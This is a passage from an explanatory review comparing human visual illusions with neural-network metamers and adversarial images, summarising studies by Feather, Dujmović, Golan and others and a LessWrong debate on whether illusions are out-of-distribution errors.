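Golan and colleagues used one trained copy of each model, so some of the disagreement with people may come from quirks of that copy. They suggest training several copies and treating each as the equivalent of one person's brain.

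### Different images that a network treats as the same

To find illusions, researchers search for identical things that a model responds to differently. In the reverse test, they search for different images that a model responds to in the same way, then check whether people also see them as alike. Metamers are physically different stimuli that a viewer can't tell apart. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look exactly like a pure yellow light.

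Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated metamers for neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They recorded the response of one of a network's processing stages to a photograph, then adjusted an image of random noise until it produced nearly the same response at that stage. Every later stage works only from that response, so the network also gives both images the same label.

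If one stage of a network passes on only the sum of two pixels, values of 2 and 8 give the same result as 5 and 5, and no later stage can distinguish the two pairs. A network has to discard some differences to recognize a dog in any position or light. If it discards the same differences as people do, people should still see a dog in the metamer.

Feather and colleagues tested metamers from ten standard networks on two groups of 22 and 21 people, who chose one of 16 categories for each image. People recognized most metamers generated from the networks' early stages, but recognition fell steadily at later stages and ended near chance, about 6%. Many late-stage images looked like noise, and people's wrong answers showed no reliable pattern, yet the networks identified the images as well as the original photographs. Five of the ten networks had been on a public ranking of how well networks predict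 brain activity, four of them in the top 11.

Training methods that don't use labels gave similar results, and so did training meant to make networks rely less on texture. The same thing happened with sound, where people listening to metamers from the late stages of speech-recognition networks mostly heard noise.

Robust training made networks' metamers significantly more recognizable to people, though still less recognizable than ordinary photographs. Training with random perturbations of the same size didn't have this effect. But among 25 robustified networks, those that resisted perturbations better did not have significantly more recognizable metamers (correlation 0.31). Robustified networks can therefore be good models to search, as the altered animal pictures showed, while still treating images that look quite different to people as the same.

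When people couldn't recognize a network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either. Feather and colleagues infer that each network ignores some differences that matter to both people and other networks. This is another reason to search several networks at once.

### When ten networks agree and people don't

Using several networks won't remove errors that they all share, so an image can transfer to many networks but not to people. Dujmović and colleagues chose 20 abstract patterns that ten networks labelled with high confidence and almost always in the same way. When people chose from four labels, all of which fitted something visible in the pattern, they picked the networks' label less often than the 25% expected by chance. Two networks chosen at random agreed on a label more than 90% of the time, but a network and a person agreed only about 10%.

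This was one of several experiments in which Dujmović and colleagues responded to Zhou and Firestone, who took people's ability to guess networks' labels as a sign of "some meaningful degree of similarity" in the features that people and machines use. The reanalysis of the older data shows how much agreement depended on the kind of image:

| Images that fool networks | Labels to choose from | Average agreement | Chance |
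|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns like television static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

People's agreement with the network also varied between images of the same kind. When people chose from 48 labels for each of 48 abstract patterns, they picked the network's label no more often than chance for 21 of the patterns. A few patterns, such as one of a chain-link fence, did look like the object. On average, though, the network's label was the ninth or tenth most popular answer.

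Dujmović and colleagues then compared different patterns that a network had put in the same category with equal confidence. One group of people picked out the patterns that looked most and least like the category, such as a penguin. Another 200 people chose from four labels for either the best patterns or the worst ones. They chose the network's label more often than chance for the best patterns and less often than chance for the worst. A researcher who published only the best patterns could make the network seem to have a human-like idea of a penguin.

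In a further test, the researchers made their own static-like images, and not one of them produced significantly more agreement than guessing.

These failures don't prove that people and networks work in fundamentally different ways. Dujmović and colleagues note that some adversarial images fail to transfer even between networks that work in much the same way. Similarly, the retrained copies of PredNet had the same design and training video, yet they often gave different results for Rotating Snakes. So neither shared errors nor different errors reliably show whether two systems work alike.

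### Are illusions adversarial examples for people?

Yang and colleagues treat human illusions and adversarial examples as largely separate. They see human illusions as by-products of a brain that interprets incomplete information, and as often useful. Radiologists, for example, benefit from Mach bands, an illusion that exaggerates the contrast where two tissues meet. Networks can show similar effects, sometimes without training on illusions. But they class sensitivity to tiny pixel changes as an AI illusion that has no human counterpart. That claim is too strong, since Veerabadran and colleagues found that very small perturbations also shift people's choices, though only slightly.

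*Optical Illusions are Out of Distribution Errors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that illusions are out-of-distribution errors, which are mistakes on inputs unlike those a system learned from. According to the post, the visual system learns to summarize ordinary scenes by making assumptions about them, and an illusion is an image that violates those assumptions. Gomez-Villa and colleagues likewise describe illusions as scenes with unusual statistics, which people misread because of an otherwise optimal way of coding images.

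A commenter on the post raised three objections:

- An attacker can make a network give almost any wrong answer, but illusions produce only a few kinds of error, which are easy to describe.
- People easily notice most illusions, while some adversarial inputs are very hard to detect.
- Fixing one class of adversarial inputs tends to reveal another, slightly harder class, whereas illusions seem easier to list.

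In the replies, the post's author pointed out that most adversarial images are specific to one model, and that many illusions also work on only some people. We know only the illusions that somebody noticed, which could explain why illusions seem easy to notice. The first objection is somewhat weaker now, because searches with robustified networks produced altered animal pictures that could steer people's answers toward any of nine animals. But the author also conceded that some adversarial examples do merge the features of two categories, as those pictures may have done.

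The claim that illusions are errors on unusual inputs is testable. If so, rarer surroundings should generally produce stronger illusions. Gomez-Villa and colleagues suggest restricting the pictures from which the generator learns its backgrounds, to see how the statistics of the surroundings affect an illusion's strength and direction.

Whether illusions count as adversarial examples also depends on who or what sets the true label. Golan and colleagues define an adversarial example as an image on which a model disagrees with whatever sets that label. For the grey squares, a photometer can set it, so everyone who looks can be wrong. A background that a search has optimized to cause that error therefore fits the definition well. For a picture of an animal, people usually set the label, so one person can be wrong about it but people in general can't.
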